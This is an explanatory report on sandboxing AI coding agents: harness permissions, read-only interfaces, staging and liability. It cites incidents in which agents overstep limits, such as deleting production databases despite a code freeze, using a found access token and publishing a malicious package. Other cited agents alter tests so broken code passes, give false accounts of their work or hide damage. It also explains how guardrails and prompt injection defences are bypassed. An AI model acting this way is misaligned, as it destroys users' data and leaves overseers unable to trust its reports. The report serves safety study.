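# Sandboxing AI coding agents: simulated and real execution, and who is liable for the damage

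## What does a coding agent do when it uses a tool?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools in a loop until a task is done. The user describes a bug or a new feature in plain English. The agent then reads the repository (the folder containing a project's source code and a record of its past versions), edits files, runs programs and reports what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor are well-known examples, and *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) puts the number of users in the millions.

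An agent's commands can delete files, leak a password or alter a production system (the live system and data that customers or users depend on). Developers therefore often put a barrier between the agent and real files and systems, and they tend to call any such barrier a sandbox. Some sandboxes stop a program from running at all, while others let it run but limit what it can access. This difference affects what can go wrong and may also affect who has to pay for the damage.

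### From a request to a result

A language model by itself only produces text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says the model "never runs anything on its own". It outputs a tool call, which is a structured request to read or edit a file, run a command or contact a service. A separate, ordinary program called the harness carries out the call and enforces the permissions. Installing Codex on a laptop installs a harness, while the model usually stays on its developer's servers.

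Bolin (2026) describes one pass of the agent loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. The harness sends the model the user's request and a list of the available tools with the arguments each accepts. The model replies with a call to the `shell` tool, giving the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file, and the folder to run it in. The harness runs the command, adds the call and its output to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then either makes another tool call or ends the loop by sending the user a closing message without one. One user request can lead to hundreds of calls.

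The model learns about the machine only through what the harness sends back. If a harness returned invented output, the model could judge it only by how plausible it looked. Simulation depends on this limitation, which also allows a model to work on a real system in the mistaken belief that it is fake, because someone has told it so.

Before running a call, the harness can check it against permission rules, ask the user, or refuse. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* lists several settings for this. In "Manual" mode, the harness asks before file edits and shell commands. In "Auto" mode, the default in recent versions, a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, when a call is refused, the model receives a rejection message as the result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could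 not proceed. A rule that blocks one way of accessing a file is therefore of limited use if the agent can still access it another way.

A side effect is any change or disclosure a tool call makes besides returning an answer. The answer may not reveal these effects. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for the operational safety of coding agents, includes a task with two plausible tools. One moves some files and adds a line to a log, while the other deletes the root folder of a shared cache. The benchmark's harness records file changes as well as printed output, because two calls that both look reasonable can leave the disk in very different states.

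A tool call can disclose information as well as cause damage. When the agent opens a file, the file's text goes into the next request to the model, and that request usually leaves the machine. If the file contained a password, no later command can undo the disclosure.

### Built-in tools and the shell

Harnesses differ a good deal in the tools they offer. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that each gave the model between 0 and 37 tools to call. Every agent that let the model act by itself had the same four abilities: reading, searching, editing and executing.

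Reading, searching and editing are usually built-in tools. The harness's programmers wrote the code for them, so the harness can determine which file a call concerns and what the call will do to it. This makes it easy to enforce a rule against writing outside the project folder.

A coding agent usually executes programs through the shell, which takes typed commands and starts other programs. Claude Code's shell tool can run any command that the user could run. The harness receives the text of the command, but the program that the command starts is not part of the harness. Zhong and colleagues show how much this weakens the harness's rules. An agent that may not open a file with the built-in reader can print it with `cat`. A filter that blocks `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, does not stop a line of Python that deletes them.

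A command that looks harmless can still do damage. `cargo build`, the standard command for building a project in the programming language Rust, also runs build scripts from the packages the project depends on. If one of those packages is malicious, its script can read the user's SSH key (a secret file for logging in to other machines) and rewrite the shell's configuration, while any approval prompt shows the user only a routine build command.

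Many agents also have tools from outside suppliers, often through MCP servers, which are small programs that give an agent access to a service such as a database or a weather forecast. Bolin explains that Codex's sandbox covers only its own shell tool, and that MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A user who turns on the sandbox and attaches a database tool could therefore leave the most dangerous tool in the session unsandboxed.

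### Adding a column to a customer table

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding agent to add a phone number column to the customer table in the shop's database. The agent reads the repository and edits the files that deal with customers. It installs a package that checks phone numbers and runs the project's tests. Then it plans a migration, a scripted change to the database's structure, and runs it on the production database. Finally, it pushes the code, uploading the new version to the team's shared repository.

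The following comparison of the steps leaves out traffic with the model's host, which every step involves. "Other people's code" means code that the shop's developers did not write and have probably never read.

| Step | Changes local files? | Runs other people's code? | Reaches outside services? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the repository | No | No | No |
| Edit files | Yes | No | No |
| Install a package | Yes | Often, if the package has an install script | Yes, the package registry |
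| Run the tests | Usually caches and logs | Yes, the new package included | Only if a test contacts a real service |
| Plan the migration | Yes, a new migration file | Usually, the migration tool | Sometimes, to look up the live database's structure |
| Run the migration | Rarely | Yes, the migration tool | Yes, the production database |
| Push the code | Only Git's own records | Sometimes, through scripts attached to Git | Yes, the shared repository and perhaps an automatic deployment |

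*Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proposes three tiers of permission for coding agents. The read-only tier allows browsing and analysis. The sandbox-edit tier adds local patches, tests and temporary package installs inside an isolated workspace. The full-access tier, which would require a person's approval, covers the network, credentials, deployment, destructive file operations and changes to Git history.

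The scheme is sensible, but the shop's job does not fit it neatly. Installing a package belongs to the middle tier, but it normally needs the network, which belongs to the top tier. The migration is harder to classify because an agent may type exactly the same command to migrate a throwaway copy of the database and to migrate the production database. The only difference may be an address in a configuration file, so nobody can tell from the command alone which tier it belongs to.

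Changes to local files are also easier to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it and can restore that copy, but Anthropic warns that this does not work for changes to databases, outside services or deployments. Those changes are external effects, meaning side effects outside the machine's own files and processes.

### Five arrangements

A harness can handle the agent's actions in five broad ways. The table lists them from most to least restrictive, using the shop's migration as the test case.

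| Arrangement | What happens to the migration | Does the real program run? | Where do the effects land? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The agent can inspect the code and propose a migration, but has no tool or credential for changing anything | No | Nowhere, apart from what reading discloses |
| Simulated execution | A stand-in computes a reply such as "1 column added" | No | In the stand-in's own records, if it keeps any |
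| Staged changes | The agent sees the new migration file in place, while the real folder stays as it was until someone applies the change | It may | In a holding area, as far as files go |
| Contained execution | The real migration tool runs inside a sandbox, perhaps against a test copy of the database | Yes | In whatever files and networks the sandbox can reach |
| Direct execution | The real migration tool runs with the user's own access | Yes | Anywhere the user's access extends, production included |

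Staging differs from the other approaches because it controls where file changes go, but not what runs. YoloFS, a file system that Zhong and colleagues built, lets the agent run real commands but holds back every file change until the user accepts it. This would completely protect the shop's source code, but it wouldn't protect the customer table if the migration tool could still connect to the production database. The tool would add the new column there before anyone reviewed the files.

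Most sessions mix these arrangements. An agent might plan with read-only tools, run the tests in a container (a walled-off environment with its own files), and then push the code directly with the developer's password.

### What the word "sandbox" leaves out

The word "sandbox" alone does not establish whether an agent runs the real program or where the program's effects land. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven agent systems, found that OpenHands can run its work in containers with separate files and network. In the code of OpenCode, another agent, "sandbox" refers to worktrees, which are extra working copies of a Git repository on the same disk. Worktrees keep two sets of edits from colliding, but they do not stop a command from deleting the user's other files. The study records no isolation for OpenCode's commands.

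Labels such as "read-only" and "dry run" can mislead in the same way. (A dry run is a tool's own mode for reporting what it would do without doing it.) Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ETAS*, collected several cases:

- A Codex sub-agent with a read-only review to do left the repository untouched but generated an unrelated image and saved it elsewhere on the disk.
- A user of the agent Aider wanted a patch to look over. The option for showing differences modified the files, and adding the dry-run option produced no patch.
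- In a security test, Claude Mythos 5 had been told that it was in an offline simulation. A configuration error had left the internet reachable, and the model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, where it affected outside users.

These are individual reports, so they don't show how often such things happen. They do show that people can check the wrong thing and get a correct result. The repository was unchanged after the review, but the agent could still have made changes outside it.

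### Who might bear the loss

Now suppose that the migration goes wrong and wipes the customers' addresses. Six kinds of party could end up with some of the cost:

- the user, here the developer who gave the agent its task and perhaps approved the command
- the employer, here the shop, which owns the database
- the agent vendor, which supplies the harness and chooses its default permissions
- the model developer, which trained the model
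- the cloud host, which runs the database or the machine on which the agent works
- outsiders, such as the shop's customers, or another company whose systems the agent reaches

One company can hold several of these roles. Anthropic is both vendor and model developer when someone uses Claude Code with a Claude model. The harness and the model can also come from different companies. Bolin notes that a user can point Codex at any service that implements the right interface.

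A party is liable for a loss if it has a legal duty to make it good, usually by paying. The duty may come from a contract or from the general law. If nobody else has such a duty, whoever suffered the loss bears it. The shop suffers a loss as soon as the addresses disappear, and liability determines whether it can pass the cost on to a vendor or a host, and whether its customers can claim from the shop. The liability boundary is where responsibility for an agent's action passes from one party to another.

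In its technical documentation, Anthropic tells developers that where a tool runs determines what their application is responsible for. Shell commands and file edits run on the developer's side, while web search and a code-execution tool run on Anthropic's servers. This division of engineering work shows who could have limited a command, but it doesn't settle who pays for damage, which vendors' contracts address separately.

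When a coding agent uses a tool, it can turn a proposal into an action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) observes that a plausible patch "is only text until the repository accepts it", and recommends separating the authority to start a run in a sandbox from the authority to change anything downstream. A bad migration script that nobody runs wastes only a few minutes of the shop's time. Once someone runs it on the production database, the loss has to be allocated, and it matters who started the run, who could have stopped it and what they knew.

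Human oversight can come before or after that moment. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common patterns: a person approves each consequential action beforehand, a person reviews the results afterwards, or the agent runs alone until a warning sign makes it stop and ask. Approval beforehand leaves a record of a human decision just before the damage, and a vendor will naturally cite it, even if the prompt showed only a routine command. In an automatic mode, there may be no such decision. The last check was the vendor's classifier, and the user may only have left the default setting unchanged.

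The parties can also be wrong about whether an agent's actions are simulated or real. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the production infrastructure of three organizations during security tests. The prompts had described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the connection was open. Anthropic attributed this to a misunderstanding with its testing partner. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later added a fourth incident. The affected organizations had no part in setting the boundary between the tests and real systems.

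## What damage have coding agents done to real files and systems?

Coding agents have wiped drives, overwritten source code, leaked passwords and deleted production databases. Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of the damage to files, using 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026. Users had filed 205 of these as issues on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and track bugs. Another 31 came from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws.

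The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents, meaning confirmed harm, 49 as exploits, meaning someone had demonstrated a way to attack, and 83 as weaknesses, meaning flaws with no demonstrated impact. They worked out the categories by hand on 100 reports, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

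### What happened to the files

Overwriting was the most common kind of harm in the 207 incidents and exploits (44%). Agents replaced working source files with placeholders or cut them to zero bytes. Deletion made up 39%, and leaks of secrets such as passwords and access keys made up 17%. These percentages exclude reports that gave no information on the kind of harm.

In 42% of cases the harm reached beyond the project folder, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) or secrets (13%). In one of these cases, Cowork, an Anthropic agent, destroyed 110 sensitive legal documents stored in Apple's iCloud. Some of the files on the user's disk were empty stand-ins for documents held online, and the agent copied the stand-ins and deleted the originals.

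In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction is known, it failed to notice the damage and carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In 21% it acknowledged the harm and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, for example by inventing test results or recovery steps. Among users, 83% noticed the damage at once, 10% found out later, and 8% never did. The cases that users never noticed typically involved silent theft of credentials and came from security researchers, so ordinary users may well have suffered similar thefts that nobody has reported.

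Among cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable: 23% lost everything affected and 17% lost part of it. Another 31% were easy to reverse, and 29% took substantial effort. The 40% probably overstates the rate for accidents in general, because people have less reason to post about a file they restored in a minute. A report also records only what its writer knew at the time. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a closer study of 30 coding-agent episodes, notes that most public reports end at a workaround and include little about longer-term recovery.

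### Mistakes by the model, the harness and the user

Of the 290 reports, Zhong and colleagues traced causes to the model in 168, the harness in 218 and the user's review of the agent's actions in 105. These counts overlap because many reports had more than one cause.

| Where the cause lay | Cause | Reports | Example or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Wrong action | 130 | An agent with orders to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code |
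| Model | Unfollowed instruction | 56 | An agent threw away three days of work with a command that the user's rules prohibited |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | The agent obeyed an attacker's text in a web page or project file |
| Harness | Guardrail failure | 147 | A rule covered one way of reaching a file and missed another |
| Harness | Rigid policy | 130 | A fixed rule allowed too much, or blocked so much that the user turned it off |
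| User | Approval switched off | 80 | The harness ran every action without asking |
| User | Uninformative prompt | 31 | The user saw a command but could not tell what it would do to the files |

Some of the wrong actions were small mistakes in a command. One agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but the shell reads that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted the home directory instead. In other cases, agents got the goal wrong, deleting files they had been asked to archive or rename, or changing tests so that broken code would pass.

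In 28 of the cases where the model did not follow an instruction, it no longer had the instruction. When a session grows long, the harness condenses the earlier conversation to make room, and a rule the user gave at the start can be lost. A more capable model would not fix this by itself, since it can't follow a rule it doesn't receive. In 38 cases the model ignored an instruction, sometimes after acknowledging it.

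The harness has the highest count of any cause, but the counts cover all 290 reports, including the 83 in which nobody demonstrated any harm. They therefore don't show that harnesses caused three quarters of the damage. Some of the reports are just complaints about permission settings. One user objected that Claude Code kept asking for approval of each edit after they had allowed all edits.

The guardrails did fail in recurring ways, though. In 77 reports, the harness's rules for its built-in tools did not apply to the shell. In 52, a filter checked the text of a command but missed what the command would do. In 41, sandboxes were a poor fit for the work. They blocked test suites and builds, which pushed users to turn them off, and they still let the agent damage any file inside the boundary. Users turned off other protections too. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so the agent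 could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Approval prompts fail in a similar way. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in a file, the prompt showed a multi-part script with its own error check and a search at the end. The option to stop asking would have allowed any edit made with the same command. In another report, an agent repeatedly deleted configuration files, and the user had approved each deletion without reading the prompt.

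On 112 small test tasks, each with a single file operation, Claude Code prompted the user an average of 0.9 times per task, Copilot 1.3 times and Gemini 2.2 times. Codex averaged 0.4 because it asked only when a command had to run outside its sandbox. A working session can involve hundreds of operations, which probably explains why people stop reading the prompts or switch them off.

The reports show that approval often provided no check, either because the user had turned it off or because the prompt gave the user too little to judge by. The 80 reports in which approval was off make up 28% of the total, but this doesn't show that turning it off causes accidents, because the study has no data on what share of all sessions ran without approval. If that share was also about 28%, the reports would show no extra risk.

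### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

The study covers files on the user's own machine, and its data end in March 2026. Two of the best-known incidents hit hosted databases instead, and the incident involving the most files happened six months later. In all three, the user had told the agent to leave live data alone or had given it work elsewhere.

Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, spent part of July 2025 building an application with the agent from Replit, a combined coding and hosting service. He posted about the project on X as he worked. A little over a week in, he declared a code freeze, an instruction to make no further changes. The agent then ran a command that deleted the contents of the production database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

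The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Replit then began automatically separating development databases from production ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

Both sides therefore agree that the deletion happened. The wording of the freeze and the agent's replies come from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. The agent was wrong about the rollback, and a user who believed it might have given up on data that was still there.

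### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car-rental businesses and kept its database with Railway, a cloud host. Its founder, Jer Crane, told the story on X, and Railway later published its own account. Together with press reports, they give this sequence:

- At some earlier date, PocketOS created an access token, a secret key that lets a program give orders to Railway. The company wanted it for routine work on internet domains. Crane says that nobody there knew it could also delete production data.
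- On April 24, 2026, the date given on the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page, the coding agent Cursor was running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 on a task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system.
- The agent found the token on the user's machine and sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, the unit of storage that held the production database. Railway's system accepted the request as it would have accepted one from a person. The whole sequence reportedly took nine seconds.
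- The volume's backups disappeared with it, because Railway kept them in the same volume. Crane said the newest backup PocketOS could still recover was three months old.
- Within ten minutes, Crane had contacted Railway's chief executive. The first replies indicated that Railway could recover neither the database nor its backups.
- The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*.
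- Within days, Railway restored the database. It wrote that the customer was running again with all its data.

Railway's account confirms Crane's on the request, the token and the deletion. The claim that all the data was recovered comes from Railway. When Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* reported the recovery, neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a similar statement.

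PocketOS had no good reason to expect this recovery. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, another customer asked to get back a volume that had disappeared on April 13. A Railway employee answered that the same type of request deletes a volume immediately and permanently. Railway's 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions customers made through the website. After the PocketOS incident, Railway widened its delayed-deletion policy.

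The rescue didn't set a general precedent either. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer asked Railway for the same help after a command inside the database had erased its contents. Railway replied that the situations were very different. PocketOS's agent had deleted the volume itself, and Railway keeps a snapshot (a saved copy of an earlier state) for such deletions. Whether data can be recovered may thus depend on which layer of the system the agent deletes it from, and users are unlikely to know this in advance.

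### The 48,000 files, September 2026

In the third case, which involved no cloud service, a developer working on Windows asked Claude Code to carry out 11 repair jobs on software for analyzing historical stock-options data. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the agent was supposed to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten jobs went well.

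The agent's last job was to rebuild the test copy, which the developer called the mirror. *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened. The agent found that the existing script could not refresh the mirror in place, so it wrote a replacement to clear out the old copy first. The mirror contained 614 junctions, Windows links that look like ordinary folders but lead elsewhere on the disk, in this case to the live project. The agent's script left the links themselves in place, but followed them and deleted what it found in the live project.

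The script ran for 103 seconds and logged 55,550 deletions. Only 7,332 of those files belonged to the old mirror; according to the developer, the other 48,218 were live. The script deleted more than 500 files a second, too fast for anyone to read the log and stop it in time. The agent recognized the mistake only after the script had finished, and then wrote "I broke something" in a message to the developer.

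The script also reached the `.git` folder, which stores the project's local history and could have limited the loss. Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had their contents. The developer admitted having no current copy in a remote repository. Antipov adds that Claude Code's built-in sandbox does not work on Windows without WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows.

This account rests almost entirely on the developer's word, and Antipov says nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss. The news stories add little confirmation, because InternetUA and SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* both retell TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, which relies on a Reddit post that is no longer online. The mechanism is plausible, since a deletion script that follows links will do this,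 but the exact figures come from one person's log.

### Why public reports give no accident rate

Public reports can show that a type of accident is possible, and often how it happened, but not how likely it is in any given session. Estimating that requires the total number of sessions, and sessions in which nothing went wrong aren't reported. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 97 of the 290 reports involve Claude Code and 28 involve Copilot. The gap may reflect a difference in safety, but it could equally reflect how many people use each product for long unattended jobs, or how readily they complain publicly.

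The person reporting damage can also be wrong about the cause. One user publicly blamed Claude Code for destroying uncommitted work, then found that the cause was a tool the user had built, which kept resetting the folder to match the remote copy. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, the evidence for what went wrong ranges from the reporter's own account to a fix that the software's maintainers confirmed.

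Prompt injection is also much more common in some collections of incidents than in others. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) catalogs 199 incidents involving all kinds of AI agents, 67 of which involved coding agents. Prompt injection played a part in 27 of those 67 (40%), while it was a cause in 21 of the 290 reports (7%) in the study by Zhong and colleagues. The most likely explanation is that a catalog of security events includes more attacks, while GitHub issues include more everyday mistakes. Neither percentage measures how often developers encounter attacks in their work.

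In both sources, destruction is more common than disclosure. Of the 72 incidents in the catalog that occurred in the wild, 32 involved data loss, 10 involved data disclosure, and 10 involved an agent breaching its containment. The agreement between the sources is only weak evidence that destruction is more common, because people notice missing files far more easily than stolen passwords.

Larger collections of incidents still don't show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) draws on 487 public disclosures, merges multiple accounts of the same event, and separates demonstrated vulnerabilities from harm that occurred in real use. This makes each record more reliable. But the registry covers only what people chose to disclose, and it states that it has no deployment figures from which to estimate failure rates.

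Experiments can measure how often agents cause damage. Zhong and colleagues gave four agents 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that also deleted the documentation. Claude Code and Copilot each caused the damage in 10 of the 11 tasks, and Gemini did so in 9. In the other two, Gemini failed to run the command. Codex's sandbox initially blocked the commands, but Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The researchers did not count this as a success because the request did not mention the hidden effect.

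These failure rates come from tasks designed as traps, such as a formatter that deletes documentation, so they don't measure the chance of an accident in ordinary work. The agents ran on models from early 2026 or before, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, and several newer generations have come out since. But the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and in some tasks the agent could have found the destructive instruction by reading a short script first.

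## What does a read-only interface prevent?

A read-only interface is a set of tools or credentials that lets an agent look at files and systems but not change them. Replit promised its users a planning mode of this kind after the SaaStr deletion. Such an interface can stop an agent from overwriting source code or deleting a table, but only if it covers every way the agent could make changes.

Developers can enforce the limit in four places, which the table lists from weakest to strongest. The example of a change to prevent is the shop's new phone number column.

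| Where the limit sits | What stops the agent from adding the column | How the change can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model follows the instruction | The model ignores the instruction or loses it in a long session |
| List of tools | The harness offers no tool for writing | Another tool on the list can write |
| Credentials | The database refuses because the agent's login may only read | The agent finds a stronger login |
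| Operating system or database | The system refuses writes from any program in the session | The write goes to a system that the limit doesn't cover |

### Four places to enforce the limit

The weakest limit is an instruction not to change anything, like Jason Lemkin's code freeze. Many products build such an instruction into a planning mode, where the agent investigates and proposes changes, or a question mode, where it only answers questions about the code. These products usually add other checks. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's plan mode instructs the model to propose changes without making them, and the harness normally blocks edits until the user approves a plan. Shell commands can still run during planning, but either a classifier reviews them or the harness prompts the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

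Most of these checks disappear if the user has made "bypass permissions" available, a mode that skips nearly all prompts. The harness then no longer blocks edits during planning, and most commands run without a classifier check or a prompt. One startup option makes the bypass mode available without switching it on. A user who starts with that option and selects plan mode has little protecting their files beyond the instruction and any blocking rules they have written.

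When the user approves a plan, the whole session moves into an editing mode, so the agent isn't limited to the steps in the plan. Depending on the user's choice and how the session started, the harness may then prompt the user about each edit, leave the review to the classifier, or skip nearly all prompts.

The harness can also leave tools that can make changes off the list it sends to the model. *What is Plan mode?* describes how Continue, another coding agent, does this. Its plan mode removes the tools for editing files and running terminal commands, but keeps web fetching and every MCP tool (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting tools to models). If the shop's developer has attached an MCP server that can alter the database, the agent can still add the column in plan mode. Similarly, a rule on file tools does not restrict a shell that is also available to the agent.

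An MCP server can limit the tools it offers. GitHub's documentation (2026) states that its server's read-only switch removes write tools even when the user has requested them by name. Only about 17% of users use the switch, according to a blog post from the Model Context Protocol project (2026).

Credentials are a stronger limit because the outside service enforces them, whichever tool the agent uses. GitHub (2022) introduced access tokens with more than 50 permissions, each of which the owner can set to no access, read, or read and write. A token could, for example, let an agent read a project's issues but not its code. The owner can also restrict a token to chosen repositories, according to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*. The MCP server may still list some tools that the token doesn't permit, but this does no damage because GitHub refuses the call.

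The reverse combination, where the token can write but the user has set the MCP server to read-only, is more dangerous. GitHub's instructions suggest keeping the token in an environment variable or a `.env` file, and programs on the user's machine can often read both. An agent with a shell could find the token and send GitHub a write request without going through the server.

The strongest read-only interfaces rely on the operating system or the database to block writes. Docker, a common tool for running containers, can attach a folder to a container as a read-only mount, so programs inside can open its files but not change them. Claude Code's optional sandbox uses a similar limit for everything outside the project folder. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* notes that the limit also applies to any script or program that a command starts, so Python code can't delete a protected file any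 more than `rm` can.

Databases have an equivalent. PostgreSQL, for example, can run a group of commands as a read-only transaction. PostgreSQL's *SET TRANSACTION* lists the commands this blocks, including all `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `DROP` commands. The shop's migration would fail in a read-only transaction because it adds a column with `ALTER TABLE`.

Each of these limits protects only one system, so an agent with read-only access to the source code folder can still change the customer table if its database login allows writes.

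### Why MCP's read-only label is only a hint

MCP also lets a server label each tool it offers. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations* defines four yes-or-no labels, called annotations:

| Annotation | Meaning when true | Value to assume if missing |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not change its environment | False |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool's changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
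| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the same call has no further effect | False |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended set of outside parties, as a web search does | True |

Under the default values, a harness should treat an unlabeled tool as one that can destroy data and reach the outside world. It might skip the approval prompt for a tool labeled read-only and show a warning for one labeled destructive.

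The server's programmers write these labels, and the harness has no way to check them. A malicious server could label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. An honest programmer could add a feature that writes data and forget to change the label. The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification therefore requires harnesses to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server (*Tools*, 2026).

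The protocol's designers disagreed about whether such labels were worth having. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of its creators, asked how a harness could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that harnesses should ignore all labels from untrusted servers. The designers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each harness decide how much weight to give it.

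According to the blog post, most harnesses treat installing a server as a sign that the user trusts it. This is weak evidence, since people often install software without examining it. The post advises developers to use network controls or sandboxing when they need a guarantee.

The label is more effective when the server enforces it. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) traces GitHub's read-only switch to code that filters tools by their `readOnlyHint`. The user still has to trust GitHub to label its tools correctly, but the restriction no longer depends on how the harness handles the label.

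### Delivering work as a patch

An agent that can't write to the project can still deliver code. It returns a patch, a text listing of the lines to add and remove, which someone else checks and applies. For the shop's new column, part of the patch might look like this:

```diff
--- a/shop/models.py
+++ b/shop/models.py
@@ -12,3 +12,4 @@
     name = TextField()
     email = TextField()
     address = TextField()
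+    phone = TextField(null=True)
--- /dev/null
+++ b/migrations/0042_add_phone.sql
@@ -0,0 +1 @@
+ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

A plus sign marks a new line, and a minus sign would mark a line to remove. The unmarked lines are existing code that helps Git find where to make the change. The second half creates the migration file, and `/dev/null` means that the file didn't exist before.

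The developer reads the patch and runs `git apply --check`, which checks whether the patch fits the current files without changing them. If it fits, `git apply` makes the edits. The developer can then run the tests, try the migration on a copy of the database, and decide whether to run it on the real one.

A patch may be applied without anyone reviewing it first. Zhong and colleagues list a built-in tool called `apply_patch` in both Codex and OpenCode. It takes a patch from the model and edits the files, so a harness that offers it lets the agent write to files.

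An agent that can't run anything also loses its main way of finding mistakes. Fu and colleagues describe coding agents as running their code repeatedly and revising it based on test results and error messages. A read-only agent has to predict what its code will do, and Fu and colleagues note that language models are unreliable when they work out a calculation in text instead of running a program.

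In the shop's case, several things could go wrong:

- The package that checks phone numbers may conflict with a package the project already uses. An attempt to install it would reveal this.
- An existing test may fail because the customer export expects a fixed number of columns.
- The agent may have made the phone number compulsory by adding `NOT NULL` to the migration. PostgreSQL would then refuse to add the column, because existing customers have no phone number. The same command would succeed on an empty test table, so only a trial on a copy with customers in it would expose the mistake.

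A careful agent might notice all of these by reading. Otherwise the developer has to run the tests, copy the errors back to the agent and wait for another patch. That may be acceptable for a one-line change but would be tedious for a job that needs dozens of test runs.

A read-only interface doesn't remove the risk of running other people's code. The agent never installs the new package its patch requires, but the developer does when testing the patch. If the package contains a malicious install script, the script runs with the developer's own access unless the developer uses a sandbox.

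### How reading can cause harm

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reference documentation defines a read-only tool as one that doesn't create, update or delete data in any system. A tool that sends the whole customer table to the model fits this definition, even though it discloses every customer's address to the company hosting the model. An MCP interest group is considering six proposals to change the tool annotations. One, from GitHub and OpenAI, deals with trust and sensitive data.

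By default, all six harnesses that Zhong and colleagues compared let their built-in tools read files in the project without asking the user for permission. Those files would normally include a `.env` file containing passwords. Cursor's tools could also read files elsewhere on the disk. In one report, an agent looking for a file in the project searched the user's entire home directory.

The harness or file system has to prevent reads of secret data because it can't undo a leak. The owner can replace a leaked password, but customers can't easily change their addresses. YoloFS, the researchers' file system, can prompt the user before any program opens a sensitive file. If a build script tries to read the user's SSH key, the user sees a prompt about that key, whatever command started the script.

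An agent can also gain write access by reading a token, as one did at PocketOS. Making every local file read-only would not have protected the production database, because the agent only needed to read the token and send a request over the network.

An agent that opens `https://example.com/?key=` followed by a password gives the password to the site's owner, even if the page is blank. Opening a link can also confirm an order or cancel a subscription. By convention, fetching a page shouldn't change anything, but the site's programmers may not have followed that convention.

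An attacker can use prompt injection to steal data even through a read-only interface. The programmer Simon Willison calls it a "lethal trifecta" when an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of that content can try to make the agent send out the data. A planning mode that can read files and fetch web pages meets all three conditions, even if it has no tool for editing files.

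Removing any one of the three stops this form of attack. GitHub's MCP server has a "lockdown mode" that filters out much of the content posted in public repositories by people without permission to change the code. This exposes the agent to less text from strangers, but it doesn't cover other websites. Many sandboxes can also limit network access, which restricts where the agent can send data.

Database queries can have hidden effects too. `SELECT` is the usual command for reading a table, but it can also call a function stored in the database, and that function may change data. PostgreSQL lets programmers create functions that run with the permissions of the function's owner, so a login that may only read tables could still change data by calling one. A read-only transaction would normally block that write, but an agent that can send any command could end the transaction and start one that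 allows writes.

Even a plain `SELECT` can block other work on the database. If the agent reads the customer table and leaves its transaction open, PostgreSQL makes the shop's migration wait. Other queries on the table then queue behind the migration, and the shop may stop working for customers. The developer can avoid both problems by connecting the agent to a read-only replica. This is a separate copy that is updated from the production database and that no one who logs in can change, but the agent could still read every address in it.

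## How do in-memory file systems and snapshots hold back edits?

An agent that can only read has to hand over a patch it hasn't tested. Developers can avoid this by giving the agent a holding area that looks like the real project. The agent edits, deletes and renames files as usual, but the real files stay the same until someone applies the changes. Another approach is to save a snapshot that the user can restore, then let the agent change the real files.

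### Copy-on-write with three files

Most holding areas use copy-on-write, which is faster and uses less disk space than copying the entire project for every session. The agent's view shares the original files, and the system copies a file only when the agent first changes it.

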